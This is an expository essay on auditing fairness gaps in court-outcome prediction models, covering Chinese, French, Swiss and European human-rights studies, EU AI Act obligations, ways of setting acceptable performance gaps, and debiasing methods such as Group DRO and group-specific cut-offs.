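
Coefficient = average of *S*(*x*) over all test cases

Here *F̄*(*x*) is the average of the *K* standardised predictions. The mean μ cancels out, so *S*(*x*) is the standard deviation of the predictions in months, divided by σ. Wang and colleagues give the example of two thieves who each stole a phone worth 4,000 yuan, one of whom got six months in prison and the other nine. If two regional models predicted six and nine months for the same theft, the standard deviation of their predictions would be 1.5 months. If σ were six months, the disagreement *S*(*x*) would be 0.25.

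To check that region was responsible for the disagreement, Wang and colleagues divided one region's cases into seven random groups and repeated the procedure for five crimes. They then compared models trained on cases with male defendants with models trained on cases with female defendants.

| Crime | Training and test cases per region | Seven regions | Seven random groups in one region | Men and women |
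|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional injury | 5,000 | 0.274 | – | 0.163 |
| Theft | 5,000 | 0.376 | 0.262 | 0.220 |
| Fraud | 2,000 | 0.457 | 0.371 | 0.216 |
| Drug trafficking | 2,000 | 0.487 | 0.304 | 0.182 |
| Traffic offences | 2,000 | 0.553 | 0.127 | 0.251 |
| Picking quarrels | 1,000 | 0.698 | 0.145 | 0.351 |
| Providing venues for drug users | 500 | 0.870 | – | 0.338 |

"Picking quarrels" is a Chinese public-order offence that covers conduct such as harassing people or damaging property. For that offence and for traffic offences, models from different regions disagree more than four times as much as models from the same region, which is good evidence of a regional difference. For theft and fraud, most of the disagreement also appears between models from the same region. The regional coefficients hardly changed between 2013–2015 and 2016–2018.

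Wang and colleagues conclude that gender matters much less than region and that courts sentence serious crimes more consistently than minor ones. The FairLex paper by Chalkidis and colleagues reverses both findings, summarising the study as showing severe gaps between genders and especially large ones for serious crimes. Santosh and colleagues also cite Wang's study for significant gender gaps. It is therefore safer to take these results from the original study.

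#### Why models can disagree when judges agree

Models trained separately on groups with identical sentencing still make different predictions. Wang and colleagues tested their coefficient on artificial groups with the same facts and varied how much the sentences differed between groups. The coefficient rose with these built-in differences, as it should. But when the sentences were identical in all seven groups, it was still 0.325 for theft. The real regional figure for theft is only slightly higher, at 0.376. Wang and colleagues consider the effect of model error small, which seems too optimistic for differences of this size.

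This noise also affects the comparison between region and gender. Two noisy models produce a coefficient about a third lower than seven equally noisy ones. In the artificial data with identical sentences, the coefficient for theft with two groups was 0.200. The real figure for gender is 0.220, which is close to what noise alone would produce, as is the regional result for theft. Region is still further above its noise level than gender is, but the difference is smaller than in the raw figures.

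The finding about serious crimes has a similar problem. The highest regional coefficients are mostly for minor crimes with only 500 or 1,000 cases per region, and models trained on little data tend to disagree more. In the gender comparison, where most crimes had 5,000 cases per group, minor crimes still had higher coefficients, so the number of cases doesn't fully explain the difference. But sentences for minor crimes probably vary less, and dividing by a smaller σ gives a higher coefficient for the same disagreement in months.

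Regional models can also disagree for legitimate reasons. A region's training data may contain few thefts of expensive goods, making its model's predictions unreliable for such cases from other regions. The texts may also omit a factor that influenced sentencing and is more common in some regions. Wang and colleagues mention local income and education as possible influences, particularly for theft and fraud.

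Agreement between models also doesn't prove that the courts agree. If two judges in the same region sentence very differently, a regional model will learn something close to their average. The coefficient for a pair of such regions could be near zero even if a defendant's sentence depends heavily on which judge hears the case.

#### Making the models agree

Wang and colleagues used the coefficient to compare two ways of reducing the disagreement. In the first, they trained the part of the model that reads the text using cases from all the regions, froze it, and then trained only the final prediction step separately for each region. The second added adversarial training, which trains the shared part to hide which region a case came from. The table shows the results for theft with two of the four types of model they tested. DGN is a network designed to predict prison terms.

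| Theft | DGN: coefficient | DGN: average error | BERT: coefficient | BERT: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 0.376 | 6.7 months | 0.305 | 5.5 months |
| Shared text reader | 0.056 | 5.2 months | 0.194 | 5.0 months |
| Shared reader with adversarial training | 0.128 | 7.4 months | 0.175 | 7.8 months |

Adversarial training made the models' predictions more similar but less accurate, for all four types of model and for both theft and intentional injury. For intentional injury, BERT's average error rose from 8.1 to 12.5 months. Wang and colleagues explain that a model without regional information can't reproduce real differences in sentencing between regions. The shared reader reduced both the disagreement between models and the error in three of the four types of model.

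With DGN, the shared reader removed 85% of the disagreement between the regional models on theft, and accuracy improved. If the models had disagreed mainly because judges sentence differently, accuracy should have fallen. Most of the disagreement the coefficient had measured was therefore probably noise from training each model on a seventh of the data. But the shared reader also had more training data, which helped accuracy, so some real regional differences may have been lost without raising the error.

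### Models of individual judges

Differences between judges can be larger than differences between regions. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) used separate models for individual judges in French appeal courts, identifying them by pseudonyms because French law restricts the profiling of judges. The data are 18,937 rulings on whether a child should live with the mother, the father or both after a separation, where the law gives judges wide discretion.

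A large language model, Llama 3.3, first turned each case into a list of facts, such as what each parent had asked for, the child's wishes and whether the parents lived near each other. Simpler classifiers then predicted the outcome from these facts. Zambrano trained a specialist model for each of the 13 judges with more than 300 rulings, and a general model on rulings by all the other judges.

The best specialist model had a macro-F1 of 92.85 on 63 rulings by one judge, and the best general model had 82.63 on 2,376 rulings by many other judges. These scores aren't comparable because the test sets were different. In a second run, with a different balance of outcomes in the training data, Zambrano tested both kinds of model on the same rulings. For the judge whose specialist model had scored 92.85, the general model scored 88.6 and the specialist 86.5 when both used the same algorithm.

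The specialist won for all 13 judges with one algorithm and for nine of them with each of the other two. If the two kinds of model were equally good, the specialist would win at least nine of 13 comparisons about 13% of the time. The 13-win result is therefore much stronger evidence than the other two, though all three use the same judges and rulings. Zambrano concludes that the judge's identity measurably influences the outcome. The results somewhat support this, but two features of the data could produce the same pattern.

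The dataset counts each child separately, with nearly two rulings per case on average. Siblings have the same parents and usually stay together, so their rulings are likely to be almost identical. Zambrano does not say whether the split between training and test data always kept siblings on the same side. If it didn't, a specialist model could have learned the answer for one child from a sibling's ruling. The general model could not have done this, because it never trained on that judge's cases.

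The other is that most of the 13 judges sat in a single city, so a model of a judge in Nancy may have learned what is typical of families or courts there. Comparing each specialist with a model trained on other judges of the same court would separate the two explanations.

Even that comparison assumes that judges of the same court receive similar cases. Zambrano describes a study of asylum decisions in which vulnerable applicants disproportionately came before judges who rarely granted asylum. If courts allocate cases this way, models of two judges can differ because of the cases as well as the judges.

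Some of the specialist models also worked surprisingly well on other judges. One trained on a judge in Besançon, in eastern France, scored 92.1 on the rulings of a judge on Réunion, an island in the Indian Ocean. The model trained on the Réunion judge scored only 84.7. With 72 test rulings, the difference could easily be chance, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each judge follows rules no other judge shares.

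## Deciding whether a gap matters in court

Macro-F1 scores of 53.7 in public law and 82.6 in penal law don't show what happens to the people who appeal. An auditor can find out by taking 1,000 appeals in each area and applying the estimated shares of approvals and dismissals that the 2021 German model identified correctly.

| | Public law | Penal law |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals the court approves | 206 | 210 |
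| Model predicts approval | 300 | 216 |
| – of which the court approves | 78 (26%) | 153 (71%) |
| Model predicts dismissal | 700 | 784 |
| – of which the court approves | 128 (18%) | 57 (7%) |

When the classifier predicts dismissal, an appeal's estimated chance of success falls from 21% to 7% in penal law, but only from 21% to 18% in public law, where the prediction is nearly useless. The results would probably be worse in both areas for pending appeals.

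### One gap in three uses

Suppose the court uses the model to sort a backlog and reads the predicted approvals first. In public law, 62% of the appellants with a good case end up in the slow pile, compared with 27% in penal law. The judges still read every appeal, so they can catch the model's mistakes and reach the right outcome. But these appellants lose months, which matter a great deal to someone in detention or a family waiting for a residence permit. A maximum waiting time would limit the harm.

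Public-law appeals as a whole don't wait longer. The model sends 300 of them to the fast pile, compared with 216 penal-law appeals, but most of those 300 will fail. An auditor who only counted the appeals from each area in the fast pile would conclude that the model favoured public law.

**Advising a litigant.** Litigants usually have 30 days to appeal to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. If a litigant with a good case believes a prediction of dismissal and misses the deadline, the lower court's ruling becomes final. Nobody can correct the error after that, and nobody will discover it, because without an appeal there is no decision to compare with the prediction. The harm from a wrong prediction of approval is limited to court fees and perhaps the other side's costs.

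A lawyer may catch the mistake. Medvedeva and McBride note that lawyers rarely tell a client simply "win" or "lose", and instead warn that the law may change or that the court may not accept the client's account. Someone who uses a prediction website without a lawyer gets neither the check nor the warnings. If such websites discouraged many public-law appeals, the court would also have fewer chances to correct lower courts and develop the law.

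When a classifier suggests an outcome to a judge, a wrong prediction in either direction can make the wrong party lose. If the judge sits in a lower court, an appeal may correct the error. After a decision of the Federal Supreme Court, the losing party has little recourse beyond a narrow revision procedure and an application to the European Court of Human Rights.

If a judge follows a wrong suggestion, the decision matches the prediction and the audit counts the prediction as correct. A performance gap could therefore shrink just because judges deferred to the model more often. A more accurate model may even be more dangerous, since judges who have found it right nearly nine times in ten in penal law have less reason to check it.

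### Whether everyone is owed an equally good tool

Chalkidis and colleagues base their demand for similar performance on equality before the law and on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of equal opportunity. The argument is most convincing when a court imposes the tool, because appellants can't choose another supreme court or the canton whose authorities made the disputed ruling. If a court spends public money on a classifier that speeds up good appeals from Zürich but not from Ticino, people in Ticino have a fair complaint, even if nobody intended the difference. They have less to complain about if a private law firm buys the same classifier, because they can hire another firm.

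Others reply that some areas of law are less predictable for good reason. The French custody rulings that Zambrano studied are an example. The French Civil Code lists matters that the judge may consider, such as the child's wishes and earlier arrangements, but does not rank them. In Minnesota, by contrast, courts must make detailed findings on each of twelve factors. A legislature that deliberately leaves room for judgment has accepted that outcomes will be harder to predict, and demanding equal scores across areas of law would treat that choice as a defect.

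This is right, but a supplier whose model does poorly on public law has an obvious motive to call public law unpredictable. Nobody has tested whether lawyers given the same facts would predict the Swiss public-law appeals better than a model. Until someone does, it is safer to assume that developers could close part of the gap.

A third position is that classifiers should not suggest outcomes to judges, even if they perform equally well across regions, areas of law and time. Medvedeva and McBride argue that judges must be independent, base their decisions on law and not defer to machines. An appellant is entitled to an answer to the arguments in the appeal, and the fact that most similar appeals failed does not provide one. Higher accuracy doesn't resolve this objection, because the objection isn't about errors.

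The best reply is that judges are inconsistent too, and a judge could use a prediction to notice when a draft departs from the court's usual practice. Medvedeva and McBride reject even this use. A court could get much of the benefit by studying such departures across many cases after they are decided, when the predictions can no longer influence the decisions.

Kapoor and colleagues think that evaluations under realistic conditions should determine which legal uses of AI are legitimate. This is sensible for sorting and advice, since researchers can measure waiting times and the quality of advice. But no measurement can settle whether a prediction is a proper reason for a judgment, and on that question the third position seems correct.

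### Direct and indirect discrimination

A gap can be unfair without being illegal discrimination. As Chalkidis and colleagues summarise EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than others in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as sex, ethnic origin, disability, religion or age. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people with such a characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule or practice is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

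The canton of the lower court and the area of law are not usually protected characteristics, but they can act as proxies for them. The Swiss Constitution's list of protected characteristics includes origin, language, social position and disability, and the European Convention on Human Rights adds national origin and property. Most Italian-language appeals come from Ticino. Many social-law appeals concern disability insurance, and public law includes disputes over residence permits, where the appellants are foreign nationals.

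A gap between areas of law can become a gap between groups of people, as an invented example shows. Suppose 70% of foreign nationals' good appeals are in public law and 30% in penal law, and the proportions are reversed for Swiss citizens. The model misses 62% of good public-law appeals and 27% of good penal-law appeals, regardless of who files them. It therefore misses 51.5% of foreign nationals' good appeals and 37.5% of Swiss citizens' good appeals.

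Foreign nationals: 0.7 × 62% + 0.3 × 27% = 51.5% missed

Swiss citizens: 0.3 × 62% + 0.7 × 27% = 37.5% missed

The model does not take nationality as an input, yet its miss rate for good appeals is 14 percentage points higher for foreign nationals. Standardising by area of law would remove this gap. That would help an auditor find the cause, but it would hide the disadvantage that matters for indirect discrimination, so the auditor should also report the unstandardised figures.

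Whether the court could justify the disadvantage depends on the alternatives. Faster justice is a legitimate aim, but the court would find it hard to argue that using the model in public law was necessary if it could sort only penal-law appeals by prediction and read public-law appeals in order of arrival.

Equal error rates don't rule out direct discrimination, so the auditor should also run an edit test that changes the appellant's nationality.

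### Differences between cantons in a federal state

Swiss cantons set their own tax rates and building rules and run their own schools, so courts in two cantons can rule differently on the same facts and both be correct. Swiss courts apply the right to equal treatment only to decisions by the same authority, so a taxpayer can't demand the neighbouring canton's rate.

The European Court of Human Rights has taken a similar view of regional differences. In *Magee v. the United Kingdom* (2000), the applicant complained that suspects in Northern Ireland had less access to a lawyer than suspects in England. The court found no discrimination, because the difference depended on the place of arrest and not on a personal characteristic. But in *Carson v. the United Kingdom* (2010), it accepted that a person's place of residence can count as a personal status, so discrimination law can sometimes apply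 to regional differences.

Federalism doesn't justify every difference in accuracy. Penal law is federal, so a lower score for one canton's penal-law appeals needs another explanation. Cantonal tax law is a harder case, because a small canton with its own rules produces few decisions for a model to learn from. Poor predictions there result partly from self-government, but the voters who chose the canton's tax law didn't choose the classifier. An auditor should therefore report results for federal and cantonal law separately.

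### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act is the most detailed law on such tools. It does not bind Swiss courts, but a Swiss supplier that sells to courts in the EU must comply with it. Annex III, point 8(a), classifies a system as high-risk if a court uses it to help research and interpret facts and law, or to help apply the law to a case. The reasons, listed in Recital 61, are possible bias, errors and opacity.

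A tool that suggests outcomes to judges clearly falls under point 8(a). The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page of worked examples, includes a system that uses the outcomes of similar cases to propose text for a decision.

It is less clear whether a classifier used to sort a backlog is high-risk. According to the same examples, software that assigns cases by workload or specialisation is outside point 8(a), and software that sorts claims by type is covered but exempt from the high-risk rules. The sorting software loses the exemption if it also goes beyond technical checks and recommends whether a claim is admissible, because that involves a substantive assessment. Predicting whether an appeal will succeed is at least as substantive, so a classifier that sets the reading order is probably high-risk. A court could still object that setting the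 reading order does not decide any appeal, and the Commission gives no example of this kind.

Tools for advising litigants mostly fall outside the EU's high-risk category for AI. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) exclude systems used by lawyers, because lawyers don't act on behalf of a judicial authority. The lightest rules therefore apply to advising litigants, the use in which errors are hardest to correct. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle questions of classification.

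For high-risk systems, these provisions bear on performance gaps:

- **Article 10** obliges suppliers to examine their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The data must also suit the geographical setting in which customers will use the system, which is the closest the Act comes to regional performance.
- **Annex IV** has the clearest requirement for group results. The technical documentation must give the degree of accuracy for the specific persons or groups on whom the supplier intends the system to be used.
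- **Article 13** covers the instructions that the court receives. In the European Commission's *Article 13*, the current text, these must include performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". But they must always include known circumstances that may affect accuracy, so a supplier that knows of a weakness in public law has to disclose it.
- **Article 15** demands an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout the system's life. The European Commission's *Article 15* adds that the supplier must declare the level and the measure, but the article sets no minimum and doesn't mention gaps between groups.
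- **Article 72** makes suppliers monitor performance after sale, without specifying results by group.

The Act doesn't define "groups of persons". A supplier might argue that people with public-law appeals are not a group in this sense, and that Annex IV therefore doesn't require a separate score for them. The documentation is not public, but equality bodies can request it through the authority that supervises the market.

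Public bodies, including courts, must assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they use it (Council of the EU, 2024). Article 27 requires them to identify the groups likely to be affected and the harm these groups might suffer, so a court has good reason to ask the supplier for scores for each group.

None of these duties on high-risk court systems applies in practice yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the starting date for the systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 72 keeps its original date, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk start on the later date. If a court adopts a system before that date and its design doesn't change significantly, the supplier and the court have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

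The Omnibus also abandoned a binding template for monitoring plans. The Commission has to publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027.

Article 4a, a new provision that already applies, makes audits easier. It lets suppliers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data would be inadequate, and nobody may pass the sensitive data to other parties. An outside auditor may therefore have to work on the court's computers. An auditor doesn't need this permission to record a canton or an area of law, but may need it to check whether either stands in for ethnic origin or disability.

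Technical standards might eventually define "appropriate" accuracy. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, which covers suppliers' quality management, and lists the rest as still in development.

### Switzerland, the Council of Europe, UNESCO and France

In 2024 the Council of Europe, a 46-state body separate from the EU, opened a convention on artificial intelligence for signature. States that ratify it must ensure that public bodies respect equality when they use AI, and must have measures to assess and monitor risks. It leaves the methods to each state and does not prescribe results by group. The Swiss government decided in February 2025 to ratify the convention and signed it the following month. It also ordered a draft law by the end of 2026, which is to cover non-discrimination and supervision, among other things.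 In the meantime, the equality guarantees in the Constitution still bind Swiss courts.

The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) adopted an ethical charter for courts in 2018. It advises courts and developers to prevent discrimination between individuals or groups. An appendix lists the prediction of court decisions among the uses that need more scientific study before they are adopted. The charter's strongest reservations are about giving judges computed trends from other judges' decisions, which comes close to suggesting an outcome. UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts and tribunals are also advisory, and likewise call for non-discrimination, accuracy and human oversight.

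Since 2019, French law has forbidden anyone to reuse the identity data of judges and court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their professional practices. Offenders risk up to five years in prison. An audit by region or area of law doesn't need judges' names, but a group may be so small that it amounts to one identifiable judge, in which case the auditor should merge it with another. Pseudonyms like those in Zambrano's study reduce the legal risk but may not remove it, since someone has to process the real names to assign them.

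| Text | Force | Results by group |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex IV | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Required in the technical documentation |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Same | Required in the instructions "when appropriate" |
| AI Act, Articles 10, 15 and 72 | Same in practice | Not specified, though Article 10 requires a check for bias |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding on states that ratify it | Not specified |
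| CEPEJ charter, UNESCO guidelines | Advisory | Recommend preventing discrimination in general terms |
| French law of 2019 | Binding | Forbids comparisons of identified judges |

### Setting an acceptable gap in advance

No law gives a figure for an acceptable gap, so the court has to choose one. If it waits until it has the audit results, it will be tempted to choose a figure that the classifier meets.

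Some auditors borrow the American "four-fifths rule" from employment law, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. The rule works badly for error rates. If a model finds 90% of good appeals in one group and 75% in another, the ratio is 83% and the model passes. But its miss rate is 10% in the first group and 25% in the second, which is two and a half times as high.

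A better way is to start from the harm. In Arvenia, the fictional country in the audit plan, every appeal currently waits ten months. The court wants to read predicted approvals after four months. The classifier predicts approval for 28% of appeals, so with the same number of judges the others will wait:

(10 − 0.28 × 4) / 0.72 ≈ 12.3 months

Appeals in the slower pile wait 8.3 months longer than those in the faster one. If the classifier finds 10 percentage points fewer of the approvals in one group than in another, good appeals from the first group will wait an average of 0.83 months longer. The court asks judges, lawyers and organisations that represent appellants how much extra waiting would be tolerable, and gives the supplier no vote. They settle on an average of one month, which gives a maximum gap of 1 / 8.3, or 12 percentage points.

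The court also needs to set a minimum share of approvals that the classifier must find in each group, because two groups can be served equally badly. If the classifier finds fewer than 28% of a group's approvals, that group's good appeals will wait longer on average than they do now, and the court would do better to pick appeals at random. A classifier with the Swiss estimates of 38% in public law and 73% in penal law would meet this minimum but clearly fail on the gap, which amounts to almost three months of extra waiting.

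The auditor then checks whether the test set is large enough. Administrative and criminal appeals have about 360 approvals each, so the margin of error on the gap is about seven points. The auditor can certify that the gap is below 12 points only if the observed gap is below about five. For a province with 92 approvals, the observed gap would have to be below two.

The court can make this easier by relying less on the predictions. If it guarantees that no appeal will wait more than 11.5 months, the predicted approvals will wait about 6.1 months, so the piles will be only 5.4 months apart. One month of extra waiting then corresponds to a gap of about 19 points, and a province with 92 approvals could pass with an observed gap of up to about eight points. However, good appeals will gain less time.

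Before the auditor calculates any scores, the court signs these rules for its original plan:

| Result for a group | What the court will do |
|---|---|
| Whole interval for the gap below 12 points, and at least 28% of approvals found | Sort the group's appeals by prediction |
| Whole interval above 12 points, or fewer than 28% of approvals found | Read the group's appeals in order of arrival |
| Interval includes 12 points | Read them in order of arrival and test again with more cases |

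The limit should depend on how the classifier is used. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes matching the Act's main requirements to how severe and uncertain a risk is. The same principle suggests stricter limits for advice to litigants, because a litigant who misses the chance to appeal cannot get it back. An advice website could show "dismissal" only in areas of law where at most 10% of the appeals with that prediction succeed. On the Swiss estimates, penal law would qualify, at 7%, but public law, at 18%, would not. Public-law litigants would see only the approval rate and a recommendation to ask a lawyer before the deadline.

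## Reducing a gap and auditing again

If the classifier's performance for a group falls outside the court's limits, the supplier can retrain it, or the court can rely on it less for that group. In Switzerland, retraining has worked fairly well for Italian-language appeals but hardly at all for public law.

### More cases, translations and joint training

The obvious remedy for a group with few training cases is to add more. In their 2022 study, Niklaus and colleagues did this with machine translation, which gave each language about 60,000 training texts, up from 3,072 for Italian. They also tried joint training, in which one multilingual model learns from cases in all three languages and can use patterns from German appeals to predict the outcomes of Italian ones. In the joint versions below, they trained only small added layers, called adapters, and left most of the original language model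 unchanged.

| Macro-F1 | German | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each language | 69.6 | 72.0 | 68.2 |
| Separate models with translations | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| Joint model | 69.9 | 71.8 | 70.7 |
| Joint model with translations | 70.3 | 72.1 | 72.3 |
| Joint model with translations and Indian cases | 71.0 | 73.0 | 72.6 |

Together, translation and joint training raised the Italian score by about four points, bringing it level with French. The last row adds translations of about 30,000 decisions of the Indian Supreme Court. These decisions help, which is surprising because a model trained on them alone scored about 50 on Swiss cases, no better than guessing. Niklaus and colleagues think the extra volume matters more than any similarity between the two legal systems.

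The software revision had already raised the Italian score by 11 points, far more than these remedies added.

Joint training raised scores in every region, most of all for cases from the lower federal courts. Public law, which already had the most training cases, gained only about two points, so a supplier should look for the cause of a gap before paying for more data.

### Training methods that use the groups

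Ordinary training reduces the average loss over all cases, where the loss measures how far the model's scores are from the recorded outcomes. A large group therefore influences the model more than a small one. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) instead reduces the loss of the worst-performing group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give an efficient way to do this. In the version that Chalkidis and colleagues used on court cases, training repeats three steps:

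1. Calculate the average loss *L*_g of each group on a batch of training cases.
2. Multiply each group's weight *w*_g by e^(*L*_g), then divide all the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss, Σ *w*_g × *L*_g.

Suppose the four Swiss areas of law start with equal weights of 0.25 and have losses of 0.65 for public law, 0.50 for civil law, 0.45 for social law and 0.30 for penal law. After one round, public law's weight is 0.30. If the losses stayed the same for ten rounds, public law's weight would be 0.72 and penal law's would be 0.02.

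Group DRO can work well when a model relies on a shortcut that fails for one group. Sagawa and colleagues tested it on pairs of sentences, where the model had to decide whether the second followed from the first or contradicted it. Ordinary models treated words such as "never" as a sign of contradiction and did badly on pairs where this was wrong. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7% and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points, but the gain depended on stopping training early. With longer training, both kinds of model fitted nearly every training case, which left almost no loss to reweight, and Group DRO improved worst-group accuracy by less than a point.

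Chalkidis and colleagues compared Group DRO with four other methods:

- **Balanced sampling** puts equally many cases from each group into every batch. Group DRO and the three methods below also do this.
- **V-REx** adds a penalty proportional to the variance of the group losses.
- **IRM** (invariant risk minimisation) adds a penalty if the final prediction step would need to differ between groups.
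- **Adversarial removal** trains a second classifier to guess the group from the model's representation of the case, and trains the model to make that guess fail.

| Swiss cases, macro-F1 | Language: mean | Language: worst | Area: mean | Area: worst | Region: mean | Region: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.8 | 65.0 | 69.4 | 56.9 | 69.7 | 63.9 |
| Balanced sampling | 66.4 | 61.7 | 67.1 | 55.5 | 67.9 | 62.3 |
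| Group DRO | 70.5 | 69.9 | 57.5 | 52.6 | 67.7 | 60.2 |
| V-REx | 67.2 | 62.4 | 66.6 | 56.0 | 68.4 | 62.4 |
| IRM | 68.3 | 66.7 | 67.8 | 55.8 | 68.7 | 63.2 |
| Adversarial removal | 62.6 | 59.0 | 65.6 | 50.0 | 67.4 | 61.5 |

Group DRO clearly helped for language. It lowered both scores for region, and the standard deviation across regions rose from 2.9 to 4.2 points. No method raised the worst-group score for area of law or region. Across four datasets and ten attributes, the five methods beat ordinary training on the worst-group score in only 15 of 50 comparisons.

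Even the gain for language needs confirming, because the Italian test set has only 812 cases. Adversarial removal did especially badly for area of law, probably because a model must distinguish a tax appeal from a criminal one to apply the right rules to either. The method also made the Chinese regional models less accurate.

### Equality by making the model worse

Across areas of law, Group DRO cut the standard deviation to 5.6 points, but only by making the classifier worse, and the worst-served area did not benefit. The mean, worst score and standard deviation together imply that no area scored much above 67. Penal law had scored 83.4 with ordinary training, so it lost about 16 points or more.

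Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term "levelling down" for reducing a gap by making results worse for the better-off group. Some training methods favour this. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.30 on penal law and 0.70 on public law. Raising the penal-law loss to 0.65 helps nobody, but it nearly eliminates the variance between the two losses. V-REx penalises that variance, so the worse model scores better under V-REx if the penalty is large enough. Group DRO minimises the highest group loss, which is 0.70 in both models, so they score equally.

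Group DRO may have failed on area of law because public law is hard to predict however the groups are weighted. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) proposes a method that could avoid this problem by reducing each group's regret, the difference between its loss and the lowest loss a model could achieve on that group. A model trained only on public law does no better there than a joint model, so the regret for public law is probably small and training would not concentrate on it. The method looks worth trying on the Swiss areas of law.

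Mittelstadt and colleagues object mainly to losses that don't help the worse-served groups. A loss for one group can sometimes help another when appeals compete for judges' time, since fewer penal-law appeals in the fast pile would leave room for others. But the supplier would have to show that this happens. Mittelstadt and colleagues would instead set a minimum acceptable rate for each group and improve the groups below it.

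The Arvenian court requires the classifier to find at least 28% of each group's approvals and limits the gap between groups to 12 percentage points, but a supplier could still meet both requirements by levelling down. If a classifier finds 73% of criminal approvals and 50% of administrative ones, the supplier could comply by lowering the criminal figure to 61% without improving the administrative one. The court therefore also needs to limit how far the classifier's performance may fall for any group.

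A gap can also widen while scores improve for every group. In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) trained models on European Court of Human Rights cases that each involved one of five common articles. Macro-F1 was 83.1 for Eastern European states and 83.3 for the others. A method that penalises overconfident outputs raised these scores to 84.2 and 87.1, widening the gap from 0.2 to 2.9 points.

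All four methods that Brandl and colleagues could apply to these cases widened the gap, though the test set probably had only about 100 cases from the second group of states. Three of them also made it harder for another classifier to predict the group from the model's representation, so hiding group information did not equalise the scores. The choice of cases seems to have mattered more than the training method, since Chalkidis and colleagues had found a gap of at least 16 points on a broader selection of cases from the same court.

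### Recent work on human rights cases

Larger models have not removed the gap between states. *HALF* (2025) tested language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, on the dataset that Chalkidis and colleagues used. The reported disparity between the two groups of states ranged from 5.6 to 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the small model Chalkidis and colleagues trained in the ordinary way. GPT-4.1-mini had no gender gap, but its overall accuracy was lower.

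El Kacemi and colleagues tried to reduce disparities by changing how a legal version of BERT represents stereotypes. The "SCM" in their title stands for the stereotype content model, which is a psychological theory, not a causal model. During training, they added a penalty that pushes apart the representations of opposite words about warmth and competence. They decided in advance to count a fall of five percentage points in the difference between groups' prediction rates as a meaningful improvement.

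Over five training runs, the difference went from 11.9 to 11.7 points for ethnicity and from 14.9 to 15.6 for gender. Pairing the words at random had similarly little effect. El Kacemi and colleagues identified the groups by keywords in the text, which are a poor guide to who the applicants were, but their decision rule and control are good examples of how to test a remedy.

### A separate cut-off for each group

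If the classifier misses too many approved appeals in one group, a court can lower the cut-off score for predicting approval in that group without retraining the classifier. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites a proof that, among rules with equal recall in every group, the best one for the decision-maker always uses group-specific cut-offs.

A new cut-off doesn't improve the ranking of appeals, so where the classifier is weak, using one to find more approvals adds many wrong predictions. On the earlier estimates for 1,000 Swiss public-law appeals, the classifier predicts 300 approvals and finds 78 of the 206 actual approvals. To bring the share it finds within 12 percentage points of the share for penal law, it would have to find 126. If it ranks the other 700 appeals no better than chance, finding the additional 48 would take about 260 more predictions of approval.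 More than half of public-law appeals would then be in the fast pile, and only 22% of the appeals in that pile would succeed, compared with 21% of all public-law appeals.

Separate cut-offs can also treat like cases differently. Suppose the classifier gives two appeals a 45% chance of success each, and the cut-off is 50% in Zürich and 40% in Ticino. Only the appellant from Ticino gets an early reading. This objection is convincing if the scores are calibrated. If the classifier underestimates the chances of appeals from Ticino, the true chance there is higher than 45%, and the lower cut-off corrects an error. Even then, recalibrating the scores for Ticino and keeping one cut-off for everyone would be better.

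*Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) uses a single cut-off because separate cut-offs for protected groups are unlawful in many regulated fields. A cut-off for Ticino could raise the same problem, because it would be nearly the same as one for Italian speakers. Banning separate cut-offs may not remove their effect. According to *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), training methods that seek the best trade-off between performance and fairness tend to have much the same effect as group-specific cut-offs, even if the model never receives the group as an input.

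A correction may also help the wrong group. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested six methods on a vendor's early-warning system. Two of them relied on the assumption that smaller groups were disadvantaged, so they favoured a group that already had an advantage. That assumption would also be wrong for the Swiss areas of law, where the largest area has the worst score.

### Withholding predictions

A court or website could show only the classifier's confident predictions. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that this raised average accuracy on five image and text datasets but often widened the gaps between groups. On a sentence-pair task, withholding half of the predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. On a set of face photographs, accuracy in the worst group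 fell because the model's confident predictions for that group were more often wrong.

Withholding predictions improved results for every group when Jones and colleagues started with Group DRO models that were about equally accurate across groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that withholding predictions can otherwise increase disparities where uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups.

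An auditor should therefore check the error rate among the remaining predictions separately for each group. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a suitable procedure. For each possible confidence limit, the auditor measures the error rate on decided cases and calculates an upper bound on it, then picks the least strict limit that keeps the bound below the target.

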